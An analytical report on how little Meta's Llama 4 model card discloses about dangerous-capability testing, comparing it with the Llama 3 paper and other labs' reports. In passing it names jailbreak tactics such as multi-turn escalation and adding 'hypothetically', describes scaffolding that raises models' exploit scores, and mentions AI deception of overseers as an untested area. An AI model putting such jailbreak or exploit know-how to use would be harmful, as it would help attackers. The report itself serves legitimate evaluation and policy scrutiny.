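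### What a reader would need to check the paragraphs

The card lacks most of what an outsider would need to repeat Meta's tests or to judge whether they were any good.

| Detail | Cyber paragraph | Chemical and biological paragraph | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test names and number of tasks | Three broad areas | None | Shows how hard and how broad the testing was |
| Scores | None, only an overall finding | None, and no finding | Shows how close the model came to a dangerous level |
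| Peer models | Mentioned without names | No mention | Shows whether the comparison was with strong or weak models |
| Elicitation | No description | No description | Shows whether testers got the best out of the model |
| Version tested | "Llama 4 models" | "Llama 4" | Shows whether refusals or filters could have lowered the scores |
| Outside testers | No mention | "Expert-designed", with no names or employers | Shows whether anyone independent checked the work |
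| Human baselines | None | None | Gives the scores a meaning |

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. A model's score of 40% on questions about a laboratory procedure is reassuring if specialists average 90%, but alarming if they average 30%. Meta would also need to have decided what score would be concerning, preferably before running the test. It doesn't give a pass mark for any test.

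Meta doesn't specify whether the testers used the pretrained or the instruction-tuned models, though it is more precise elsewhere in the card. It writes that experts assessed "the post trained model" for child safety, and that all reported evaluations used models stored in bf16, a 16-bit number format, rather than the compressed copies.

Meta also does not specify whether it ran the dangerous-capability tests on Scout, Maverick or both. Maverick is clearly the stronger model. It scored 69.8% to Scout's 57.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 43.4% to Scout's 32.8% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Testing Scout alone would probably understate what Maverick can do.

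Those two benchmarks are about the closest thing in the card to a measurement of any of the framework's enabling capabilities, which include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, but they are only loose measures. Someone can answer exam questions without being able to work out why an experiment failed and fix it, and writing a correct program is a different skill from breaking into someone else's.

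Stanford CRFM quoted both paragraphs in full and gave Meta a point for naming the risks it had considered. It gave no points for results of risk evaluations, for code and prompts that would let others repeat them, or for information about outside evaluators. Meta did get a point for its ordinary capability results, for which it publishes scores. The index awards the points on outside evaluators even to a company that discloses it used none, so Meta's zeros there mean that it did not say whether it used any.

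Other companies published much more at the time. The Future of Life Institute counted the pages each company gave to frontier risk, which also includes dangers Meta's framework didn't cover, such as AI systems that automate AI research.

| Model | Pages on frontier risk | Cyber tests that the company described |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 36 | 58 capture-the-flag challenges in five categories, three simulated networks, and 39 tasks from the public benchmark Cybench |
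| o3 | 16 | 100 capture-the-flag challenges at three levels of difficulty, and two attacks on a simulated network |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | An earlier published suite, plus 50 new challenges in four categories |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | Three areas of capability, with no details |

A longer report doesn't necessarily describe better tests. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published quantitative results in both cyber and biology, so concern about helping attackers can't explain why Meta published none. Meta compares better with the developers of DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and GLM-4, for which the institute found no dangerous-capability tests at all. Meta may also have tested Llama 4 thoroughly and written up very little of it.

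### How elicitation can change a result

Elicitation is probably the least obvious missing detail. It covers the prompts, tools and number of attempts testers use to bring out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists it, along with consistent procedures and suitable baselines, among the design choices that need careful attention for an assessment to produce valid findings. Meta had already learned from one of its own benchmarks how much elicitation matters.

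*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, April 2024) introduced tests of whether language models can exploit flawed software. The researchers randomly generated small programs, each with a planted flaw, so that a model could not have memorised the solutions. The model had to supply an input that would exploit the flaw.

Some of the programs had a buffer overflow. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and if a program doesn't check the length of its input, a long input spills over into whatever is stored next. In one example, the number 11 is stored just after a 92-byte buffer. A model gets half a point for an input that changes the number and a full point for one that changes it to something between 8316 and 8337. To get the full point, the model has to work out exactly how long the input should be and what it should end with.

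Most models scored zero on the buffer-overflow tests, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from all the exploitation tests that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that the tests were unrealistically difficult. Meta's prompt gave the model the program's source code and required it to reply with only the answer, so it could not write out any reasoning. The model also could not run the program to see what happened. Human researchers, by contrast, form a theory about the flaw, try something and adjust.

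Glazunov and Brand had built a system called Naptime that lets a model work in a similar way. The model can reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing in memory. It gets up to 16 steps in each attempt, and the software checks automatically whether the attack succeeded. The researchers also allowed several independent attempts at each problem. These are their buffer-overflow scores:

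| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from the 5% that Meta had published to 100%, without any change to the model. Most of the gain came from giving it room to reason and tools. Extra attempts did little by themselves. With Meta's prompt, every success in the repeated runs earned half a point, so the researchers expected scores to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

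The gains were smaller on a harder set of memory-corruption tests, where GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Part of that rise came from software the researchers had added to the test to detect memory errors more reliably. Some of the programs also had an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger. After the researchers removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt, each with 20 attempts and the same error detection.

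None of this showed that the models were dangerous in 2024. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would make a real difference to security researchers' daily work, since finding the right place to look in a large system is much of the job. They also didn't test a Llama model. Meta's conclusion may well have been right, but its low scores were weak evidence for it, because they reflected the test's restrictions as well as the models' limits.

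Meta's researchers accepted the point, at least in part. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) wrote that their exploitation benchmark still used zero-shot prompting (asking for the answer directly, without worked examples). They added that Naptime had shown tools could improve the results, but left those improvements to future work. Because they disclosed this, readers of the paper know to treat the scores as a lower limit.

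Meta had a policy on elicitation by the time of Llama 4. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Meta among seven companies whose policies cover elicitation. Meta's framework rightly promises to account for the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use, and Meta may have done so when it tested Llama 4. But the card doesn't show whether the testers used something like the 2024 prompt or something like Naptime.

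Comparing Llama 4 with peer models would not have fixed a badly elicited test, because poor elicitation can hide the difference between a weak model and a strong one. With Meta's original prompt and one attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo score almost equally badly. With Naptime and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 1.00. A finding that Llama 4 did no better than its peers would therefore mean little unless the testers had elicited every model's abilities well.

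The number of attempts matters more for open weights than for a monitored service. Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that runs a model on its own servers might notice a customer repeating the same suspicious request. An attacker with a private copy of Llama 4 pays only for computing time, and when the goal is to crash a program, a simple script can identify the attempt that worked.

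## Whether the published statements place Llama 4 at a risk level

Under Meta's framework, a model's risk level determines whether the company may release it. Neither the model card nor the launch post gives a level for Llama 4. A reader can infer what Meta probably decided, mainly from the models' release, but that inference depends on assumptions that those documents don't confirm.

### Where a level might have appeared

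The heading "Critical Risks" in the model card introduces a list of subject areas and is not a risk rating. The list includes child safety, which isn't among the framework's catastrophic outcomes. If Meta had rated Llama 4 critical, the framework would have required it to stop developing the model.

The rest of the card doesn't place Llama 4 at a risk level. Meta describes a three-part strategy for managing risk after release, which is to help developers deploy the models safely, protect those developers from hostile users, and protect the wider community from misuse. In the closing section, Meta warns that testing "has not covered, nor could it cover, all scenarios", but this is a general caution about unpredictable answers. Neither the card nor the launch post names the Frontier AI Framework. In the post, Meta refers to "the most severe risks" without grading them.

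Outside surveys could also have revealed a risk level for Llama 4. One question in Stanford CRFM's index is whether a developer evaluated its model's risks before release and published the results. The answer recorded for Meta, which either Meta or Stanford's researchers may have written, is the framework's passage on how staff assess residual risk. Stanford CRFM gave no point for it because the passage describes an assessment without disclosing the result. Meta did get a point for publishing risk thresholds, but not for disclosing where Llama 4 falls relative to them.

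The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in its entry on Llama 4's chemical and biological testing that Meta had disclosed no "safety framework classification", meaning a grade under the company's own policy. The institute collected evidence until 8 November 2025, seven months after the model's release. It also drew on a company survey about safety practices, frameworks and teams, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered but Meta did not.

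Several competitors did publish classifications. According to the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic classified Claude 4 Opus as requiring its AI Safety Level 3 protections and published a separate 25-page report on them. According to the December edition, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached either of the cyber levels the company tested for, but had crossed an early-warning threshold for one of them. xAI, however, published test results for Grok 4 without a classification.

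### Inferring the level from the release

Without a published level, a reader has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The framework allows Meta to release a model only if Meta rates it moderate.
2. The framework applied to Llama 4.
3. Meta released Llama 4.
4. Therefore Meta rated Llama 4 moderate.

The argument also assumes that Meta followed its own policy.

The framework forbids publishing pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a high-risk model for anyone to work with, which the glossary calls a "full release". The table of thresholds has "Do not release" beside the high level, and Meta repeats in the section on evaluation that it will not release such a model externally. The ban in the table is wider, because the glossary counts deployment inside Meta's own products as a form of release, but both bans cover a full release.

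A moderate rating would also require Meta to have found no significant uplift towards any of the eight scenarios, because significant uplift towards one is enough to make a model high risk. Meta gives no sign in the card of having tested one of the eight, the development of a novel biological agent.

Inferring from Llama 4's release that its risk is "moderate" assumes that Meta followed the framework it had published two months earlier. That assumption is reasonable, but the inference can't show whether Meta complied, because it would give the same answer if Meta had released a high-risk model in breach of the framework.

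### Whether the framework covered Llama 4

The framework defines its scope in two different ways. In the introduction, Meta applies it to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but in the appendix, "frontier AI" means only models that exceed those capabilities. A model that only matches the most advanced ones is therefore covered under the first definition but not the second.

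Neither passage specifies which tests determine a model's standing, or whether Meta assesses that standing when it plans the model or when it releases it. If Meta expected Maverick to match the leading models when it planned the project, it may have applied the framework even though competitors had moved ahead by April 2025.

The launch post gives a fair idea of how Meta saw the models at the time. The last two columns below are a judgement based on the comparisons Meta chose to make.

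| Model | Competitors that Meta compared it with | Covered if it must "match or exceed" | Covered if it must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Mistral 3.1 | Probably not | No |
| Maverick | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek v3 | Arguable | Probably not |
| Behemoth (unreleased) | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Pro | Probably | Arguable |

Meta could have compared Maverick with stronger competitors than these. *What to know about Meta's Llama 4 model family* (TechTalks, 2025), published the day after the release, lists Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models that had come out within a short period. Meta did not claim in the launch post that Scout or Maverick matched any of them in capability. It called Maverick the best multimodal model "in its class", and even for Behemoth it claimed state-of-the-art results only among "non-reasoning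 models", which excludes models that work through a problem at length before answering.

TechTalks wrote that Llama 4 matched many state-of-the-art models on key benchmarks, which would help bring Maverick within the wider definition. But the site had a day to prepare the article, so it was probably relying on Meta's figures.

In the introduction, Meta seems to distinguish "our" forthcoming models from the most advanced ones in general, so the industry's leaders are a more natural comparison than Meta's earlier models. If "the most advanced models" meant Meta's own, Maverick would easily qualify. On GPQA Diamond, it scored about 21 points above the 49.0% Meta reports for Llama 3.1 405B. Scout's case would be weaker even by that standard, since its pretrained version scored below the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on both general-knowledge tests and on mathematics.

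Meta's actions also suggest that the framework covers Llama 4. The cyber paragraph uses the framework's vocabulary, which would be odd if Meta thought the policy irrelevant. Meta later applied the framework's thresholds to Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code with only 32 billion parameters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as competitive with larger and proprietary models on software engineering benchmarks, a more modest claim than those Meta made for Maverick. If the framework covers Code World Model, it is hard to see why it wouldn't cover Maverick.

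This evidence is limited because Meta assessed Code World Model after it released Llama 4, and may have widened its practice by then. A company can also apply a policy's tests to a model without accepting that the policy's release rule applies. Still, Meta probably treated Maverick as covered by the framework. Whether it treated Scout the same way is less clear, although Meta wrote one set of risk paragraphs for both models and may have assessed them together.

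If the framework did not apply, Llama 4 would have no risk level, and readers could not infer from its release how much uplift Meta thought it gave. A model that trails the leaders may be less likely to make a new kind of attack possible, but general benchmarks are only a rough guide to what a model can do in a particular area of biology or hacking.

### What the cyber finding rules out

Meta's finding that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" is the only published result that readers can compare directly with the framework's levels.

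Meta's statement does rule out the critical level. A model stays at critical only if Meta finds no further barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe, and such a model would plausibly enable the catastrophe.

The high level is harder to exclude. A high-risk model can't carry out any scenario, so by Meta's reasoning it can't enable the catastrophe, however much uplift it gives. Read literally, Meta's finding is therefore true of every high-risk model as well as every moderate one, and it can't show whether Meta was allowed to release Llama 4.

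Cyber 1 is the compromise of a well-protected company network. The techniques Meta lists for it include getting into the network, gaining wider permissions on a machine, moving to other machines, finding sensitive data and copying it out. Suppose a model cuts the time an attacker needs to gain wider permissions from two days to an hour (both times are invented), but can't move between machines in a fully patched network. The model doesn't enable Cyber 1, because it can't run the attack from end to end. It still fits the framework's description of high risk, because it greatly improves performance on one of the key tasks.

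Scams, which Cyber 3 covers, are a more realistic example for a 2025 chat model. A model fluent in a dozen languages might help a scammer a great deal with gaining a victim's trust but not at all with moving the money. Whether Meta would call that significant uplift depends on the baseline, since many other chatbots could already write persuasive messages by April 2025.

The table compares these possibilities under two readings of the finding. Under the broad reading, "risk plausibly enabling" a catastrophe includes substantial help with part of the work.

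| What the model can do | Level under the framework | Consistent with the finding, read literally | Consistent with the finding, read broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a scenario that no existing tool can, with no further barrier to catastrophe | Critical | No | No |
| Complete such a scenario, but another barrier remains | High, once Meta has added the barrier to the framework | Yes | No |
| Give significant help with a key task, but not complete any scenario | High | Yes | No |
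| Give no significant help | Moderate | Yes | Yes |

There is a good case for the broad reading. A model that makes one difficult step much easier raises the chance of a catastrophe even if people have to do everything else, so in ordinary English it does "introduce risk". Meta also says it looked for capabilities that could help human attackers, so a summary of its tests ought to cover uplift.

The main argument for the literal reading is that the framework uses "enables" a scenario for critical models and "uplift" towards one for high-risk models. Meta begins the cyber paragraph by asking whether Llama 4 can "enable" catastrophic outcomes, and it uses the same verb in the finding. If Meta had meant to rule out significant uplift, it could have used the framework's wording for that.

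The broad reading is probably closer to what Meta meant. Meta wrote the card for developers and may not have chosen each verb with the threshold table in mind. It would also be strange for Meta to publish this reassurance about a model it privately considered too dangerous to release. But that last point uses the release to interpret the finding, so a reader who relies on it can't count the finding as separate evidence that Llama 4 was moderate risk.

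### Chemical and biological risk

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta asked whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase" what malicious actors can do, which is closer to the question that decides a release. If Meta had reported that it could not, a reader could have fairly easily inferred a moderate rating, though with some doubt about whether "meaningful" and "significant" mean the same thing.

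Meta didn't report an answer, so there is no finding to convert into a risk level. The rating for this domain is inferred only from Llama 4's release, assuming that the framework applied and that Meta followed it.

Those assumptions may well be true, and most likely Meta's staff saw no significant uplift and left that conclusion out of the card. But Meta could have written the same paragraph and released the model in other circumstances. The tests might have been inconclusive, and senior staff might have treated a lack of evidence for uplift as good enough. Or Meta might have regarded Llama 4 as outside the framework and run the tests as ordinary good practice, without assigning any risk level.

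The cyber finding can't fill this gap, because the two domains call for different knowledge and a model can be much closer to a dangerous level in one than in the other. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its own policy, while the Future of Life Institute's December index records only that the company was tracking the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's "High" isn't equivalent to Meta's, but the example shows why a developer needs to state a conclusion for each domain.

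### What would have settled the matter

Meta could have placed Llama 4 at a risk level in one sentence, such as "We assessed Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick under our Frontier AI Framework, and both are within the moderate threshold for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological risks." This would have confirmed that the framework applied to both models, removed the doubt about uplift in the cyber finding, and supplied the missing conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. If Meta thought Llama 4 fell outside the framework, it could also have said so in one sentence.

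Meta published a nearly identical statement about Code World Model later in 2025, rating it "moderate" in *CWM* (2025). A similar statement about Llama 4 would still have been Meta's own judgement, unsupported by scores, but outsiders would have had a definite claim to test against the released weights.

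## The comparison with the Llama 3 paper

Meta had stated a conclusion about chemical and biological weapons for its previous generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper by Meta's Llama Team dated 23 July 2024, has a section on these weapons and cyberattacks. It covers automated tests and two uplift studies, in which people attempted attack tasks with and without the model. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 too, so open release can't explain why it published so much less about Llama 4 under nine months later.

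The paper reports results for the Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters (405B). Meta had released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, three months before the paper, so a delay between weights and paper was not new, but Meta seems never to have published an equivalent paper for Llama 4.

### The two disclosures side by side

| | Llama 3 paper, July 2024 | Llama 4 card, April 2025 |
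|---|---|---|
| Length of the cyber, chemical and biological text | More than 1,000 words and two charts | About 175 words |
| Named tests | CyberSecEval tests and new ones, six in all | None |
| Scores | Figures for four of the six cyber tests, none for the uplift studies | None |
| Study design | Two uplift studies, each comparing people with and without the model | Unnamed challenges for cyber, unspecified evaluations for chemical and biological weapons |
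| Participants | 62 volunteers in the cyber study, no number for the other | No mention of any |
| Tools given to the model | A Linux machine for automated attacks; web search, scientific papers and code execution for the weapons study | No description |
| Peer models | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Mixtral, on one of the cyber tests | "Peer models", without names |
| Conclusion on cyber | "Insignificant uplift" for novices and experts | No risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" |
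| Conclusion on chemical and biological weapons | No significant uplift, and a low risk from release | None |
| Stated limits | Testing can't identify every risk, and users may find new ways past the safeguards | Testing can't cover every scenario |

Model cards are normally shorter than research papers, which explains some of the difference in length. The missing conclusion would have taken one sentence, so the shorter format doesn't explain its absence.

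The two documents are most alike in their statements of limitations, which are not very useful. Meta gives a general warning in both but does not discuss the weaknesses of the cyber, chemical or biological tests.

Meta didn't always name competitors in 2024 either. It kept them anonymous in the tests of how often models break content rules, and explained in a footnote that the benchmarks are internal and outsiders can't reproduce the numbers. The Llama 4 card also leaves peers unnamed, but it doesn't include an explanation.

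### What the Llama 3 cyber scores show

For Llama 3, Meta used its public CyberSecEval suite and added new tests for phishing and automated attacks. The results below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and the last column is a judgement about what each test measures.

| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure coding | Larger models wrote more insecure code | Risk to ordinary programmers |
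| Code interpreter abuse | The 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts, the 70B model with 3.8% | Willingness to run harmful code |
| Prompt injection (instructions slipped into the text a model reads) | Attacks on the 405B model succeeded 21.7% of the time | Risk to products built on the model |
| Vulnerability identification | No better than common tools that don't use a language model | Help to an attacker |
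| Spear phishing (deceiving a chosen target) | The 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts, the 405B model in 14% | Help to an attacker |
| Attack automation | No break-ins, in 20 runs for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B model | Help to an attacker |

Only half of these tests are very informative about what an attacker could achieve. The 10.4% figure is the most striking, but it measures compliance, and anyone with the weights can retrain a model to comply. The insecure coding and prompt injection results matter mainly to people who use the model for legitimate work.

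The Llama 3 paper includes figures that let readers see problems with Meta's summary. Meta concluded that Llama 3 had no "significant susceptibilities" in generating malicious code or exploiting vulnerabilities, but a few lines later called the 405B model "particularly susceptible" to malicious code-interpreter prompts, with which it complied 10.4% of the time. Readers can decide whether that rate is significant. They can't check the Llama 4 card this way because it reports only an overall finding.

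The automated attack test is the closest to the scenarios Meta later put in its framework. Meta set up each model to attack another machine with known flaws by writing Linux commands, running them, reading the output and trying again. Both models were good at finding open ports and network services and moderately good at identifying flaws, but neither got into the target machine.

A reader can also estimate how much the failures prove, because Meta gave the number of runs. A model with a 12% chance of breaking in on each run would still fail 23 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.88²³ ≈ 0.053). The 405B model's result therefore makes a high success rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. A modest rate matters because an attacker can run the model as often as he likes.

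The phishing test is weaker because Llama 3 70B both simulated the victim and judged whether the attack had worked, so no person was deceived. Oddly, the smaller model did better than the larger one. This could be chance, which is hard to rule out because Meta doesn't give the number of attempts, or it could come from using the same model as attacker, victim and judge.

The vulnerability result is probably a lower limit on Llama 3's ability. It comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which Google's Project Zero researchers had shown a month earlier how much poor elicitation can lower scores.

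### The two uplift studies

The cyber study had 62 volunteers from Meta, 31 with experience of attacking computer systems and 31 novices. Everyone first tried a simulated hacking challenge with the open internet but no language model, then a second of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405B model. Meta compared how many phases of the attack people completed and found no significant uplift for either group.

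Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have made the model look more helpful than it was. A slightly harder second challenge could have hidden real help. Meta could have separated these effects by giving half the volunteers the model first and swapping the two challenges around, but the paper doesn't mention this.

The groups were also small. If half of the 31 novices completed a given phase in each stage, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points, treating the two stages as independent. Comparing people with their own earlier results should narrow that margin, but a modest benefit to novices could easily have gone unnoticed.

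The chemical and biological study was more elaborate. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, covering how to acquire an agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The study then ran as follows:

1. Meta assigned each team either to a control group with internet access only or to a group that also had Llama 3.
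2. Teams in the second group could use the model with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.
3. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success.
4. The experts went through a Delphi process, a structured way of bringing separate judgements closer together, and Meta pooled the scores for each stage into one overall score.

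Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it looked separately at the 70B and 405B models and at the chemical and biological scenarios. After checking these results with specialists, it judged the risk to be low that releasing Llama 3 would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

This account is detailed compared with the Llama 4 card, but it leaves out the number of teams, the scores and the size of any difference between the groups. Meta says a preliminary study and a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs) showed that the sample was large enough. That depends on the size of the effect the study was meant to detect, which Meta doesn't give. The separate results for each model and weapon type are even less informative, because each is based on only some of the teams.

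The study also covered less than its conclusion might suggest. Participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work. No team consisted of highly skilled specialists, so the study provides little evidence about the kinds of attacker in two of the three chemical and biological outcomes that Meta later put in its framework. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" also does not state whether participants used a version of the model that would refuse dangerous requests. If they did, refusals that an attacker could remove may partly explain the low uplift.

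In one respect, the 2024 studies measured something more useful than the framework requires. Their control groups had the internet but no language model, so the studies measured everything that Llama 3 added, whereas under the framework the control group may use existing AI models as well as the internet.

### From "uplift testing" to unspecified evaluations

The Llama 4 paragraph on chemical and biological weapons is almost certainly a revision of the Llama 3 one. Both begin with the aim of assessing risks "related to proliferation of chemical and biological weapons". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* then reports "uplift testing" to assess whether the model "could meaningfully increase the capabilities of actors to plan such attacks". The Llama 4 version, which Stanford CRFM quotes in full, keeps nearly the same question but has "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" in place of "uplift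 testing".

The Llama 4 evaluations also addressed a broader question than the Llama 3 study, which was about planning an attack. They were about whether someone could "plan or carry out" one. Carrying out an attack involves practical skills that are harder to test than planning, so Meta needed more evidence for Llama 4, but it described less than it had for Llama 3.

Meta may have run an uplift study on Llama 4 and left it out of the card, or it may have replaced the study with cheaper tests, such as sets of questions written by experts. The framework, which Meta adopted between the two releases, would allow that substitution if Llama 4 had turned out to lack an enabling capability.

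If that is what happened, the framework led to less testing with people than Meta had done without it. Meta had thought the 405B model capable enough to justify an expensive uplift study, and Maverick easily beat that model on difficult science questions. It is hard to see why Maverick wouldn't need a study too, unless Meta had come to trust its other tests more.

The Llama 3 paper's conclusion of "no significant uplift" is very close to the framework's definition of moderate risk, although Meta wrote it before the framework existed. Its absence from the Llama 4 disclosures therefore matters for the risk level too.

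Meta reported that Llama 3 gave people no significant advantage in simulated cyberattacks. For Llama 4, it ruled out only that the model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, so its conclusion doesn't cover ordinary hacking.

### Criticism of the Llama 4 card

Four days after Llama 4's release, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics had faulted Meta's safety card for its "lack of length and detail". The following week, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) compared the card in length and detail with Google's new six-page card and said that AI safety experts had criticised Meta's as well. In August, Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) called Meta's card "about as brief and limited in detail" as Google's.

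All three articles appeared in the same magazine and were mainly about Google, so they amount to one report of criticism that the magazine repeated. The two April articles don't name anyone who criticised Meta's card. They quote Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called Google's documentation "meager". He also complained that some major labs' safety reporting had failed to keep pace with their releases. That complaint fits Google better than Meta, because Meta published its card with the model and was criticised for how little the card contained.

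Meta soon compared less favorably with Google. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute counted 17 pages in a Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and 14.5 in Meta's when printed from a browser, but Google devoted far more pages to frontier risk.

The institute also gave a short verdict on each company's tests. For both cyber testing and chemical and biological testing, it gave Llama 4 "Minimal details" and "No quantitative results", OpenAI's o3 "Moderate level of detail", and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus "High level of detail". It found nothing from Meta on a model's ability to do AI research or to deceive its overseers. But Meta's framework didn't include those areas, and the Llama 3 paper's section on dangerous capabilities doesn't cover them either.

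Stanford CRFM's criticism was more specific. Its researchers noted the missing results and wrote that they couldn't tell whether Meta's assessments related to the risks it had listed, or whether they were "precise quantifications of risk". A developer earns the point for risk evaluation only if it publishes clear, quantified evaluations of most of the risks it names.

The Llama 3 paper would have done better on that test, but might still have failed it. It reports compliance and attack success rates for cyber risk, but gives no figures for its chemical and biological study, so an outsider could learn Meta's conclusion from that study but could not calculate anything from it.

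A longer Llama 4 card wouldn't necessarily have been convincing. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argues that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. He also thinks the companies fail to bring out everything their models can do, and that outsiders can't tell how serious this problem is.

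The reasoning behind the Llama 3 uplift studies is clearer than that. If people with the model do no better than people without it, the model probably isn't much help to people like them. But the evidence is weak, because the cyber study was small and Meta published no scores from either study.

### Replies to the criticism

Neither of Fortune's April articles includes a response from Meta about the Llama 4 card, and the indexes list none that addresses the missing risk results. Stanford's entry on safety measures has an "Updated" answer with extra material on Llama Guard 4, so someone revised parts of the entry without supplying those results. The replies below are therefore mostly arguments Meta could make, and only one is partly supported by something Meta wrote.

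**Outsiders can test the model themselves.** This is a good argument, within limits. Researchers with the weights don't have to trust Meta's account. They can remove the refusals, add tools and retrain the model, which the developer of a closed model rarely lets them do. The closest the record comes to this argument is an answer in Stanford's index that "any developer can benchmark inference", but the question was about computing time and speed, not risk.

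Testing by outsiders can't replace testing before release, though, because Meta can't withdraw the weights if the results are bad. Outside testing is also expensive. A software company can run a set of hacking challenges, but few groups can recruit dozens of volunteers and a panel of weapons specialists. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025), for example, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz cites an early red-teaming exercise on Llama 4 by the company Virtue AI. It reported noticeable weaknesses, but he noted that it seemed to cover only mundane risks, as distinct from the possible catastrophic risks of open weights, such as someone retraining the model for harm.

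**Detail can help attackers.** Meta has partly made this argument itself, as a reason for withholding its full list of enabling capabilities, although it didn't apply that reasoning to the Llama 4 card. There is also some support for it in the safety commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024. As Nolan and Kahn describe them, companies may withhold information that "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to its benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed information with governments. (Whether Meta kept that commitment is a separate question.)

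This reply is less convincing because Meta published scores and conclusions for Llama 3 in 2024 without apparent concern. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* even lists ways to get harmful answers out of the model, such as escalating a request over several turns or adding the word "hypothetically".

Commercial sensitivity is a slightly better reason for keeping peer scores private, since Meta might not want to publicise where Llama 4 did worse. But Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper reported that Llama 3 405B was on average more vulnerable to prompt injection than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro.

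**Llama 4 didn't lead the field.** Meta hasn't made this argument about the card, but others have given evidence for it. After the release, Mowshowitz described Meta as "clearly not on the frontier". He presumed that the main defence on catastrophic misuse was that "these models lack the capability to cause new trouble", at least until Meta released Behemoth. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even Behemoth, in an early version, fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on several benchmarks.

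Maverick also appears to have been trained with much less computation than Llama 3 405B. A comment published with Mowshowitz's post estimates about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for Maverick, using the common rule of six operations per active parameter per token (6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴). Meta gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3 405B, about 17 times the estimate for Maverick. The commenter put Maverick's total at roughly a hundredth of what the newest leading models had used.

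This is probably the best reason to think Llama 4 posed little new danger, but it can't replace test results. Computing power is a poor guide here because Maverick learned partly from Behemoth's outputs and outscored the 405B model with far less computing power. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, Maverick scored 43.4% and the 405B model scored 27.7%, according to the benchmark table that Stanford CRFM reproduces. Readers therefore can't assume that Meta's reassuring results for Llama 3 also apply to Maverick. The assumption is safer for Scout, which scored only five points above the 405B model on that test, though Scout also beat it on the science questions.

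Maverick may have added little risk, because attackers could already download DeepSeek-R1, a stronger open model. But the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests for R1 either, so comparing Maverick with R1 can't show how much risk already existed.

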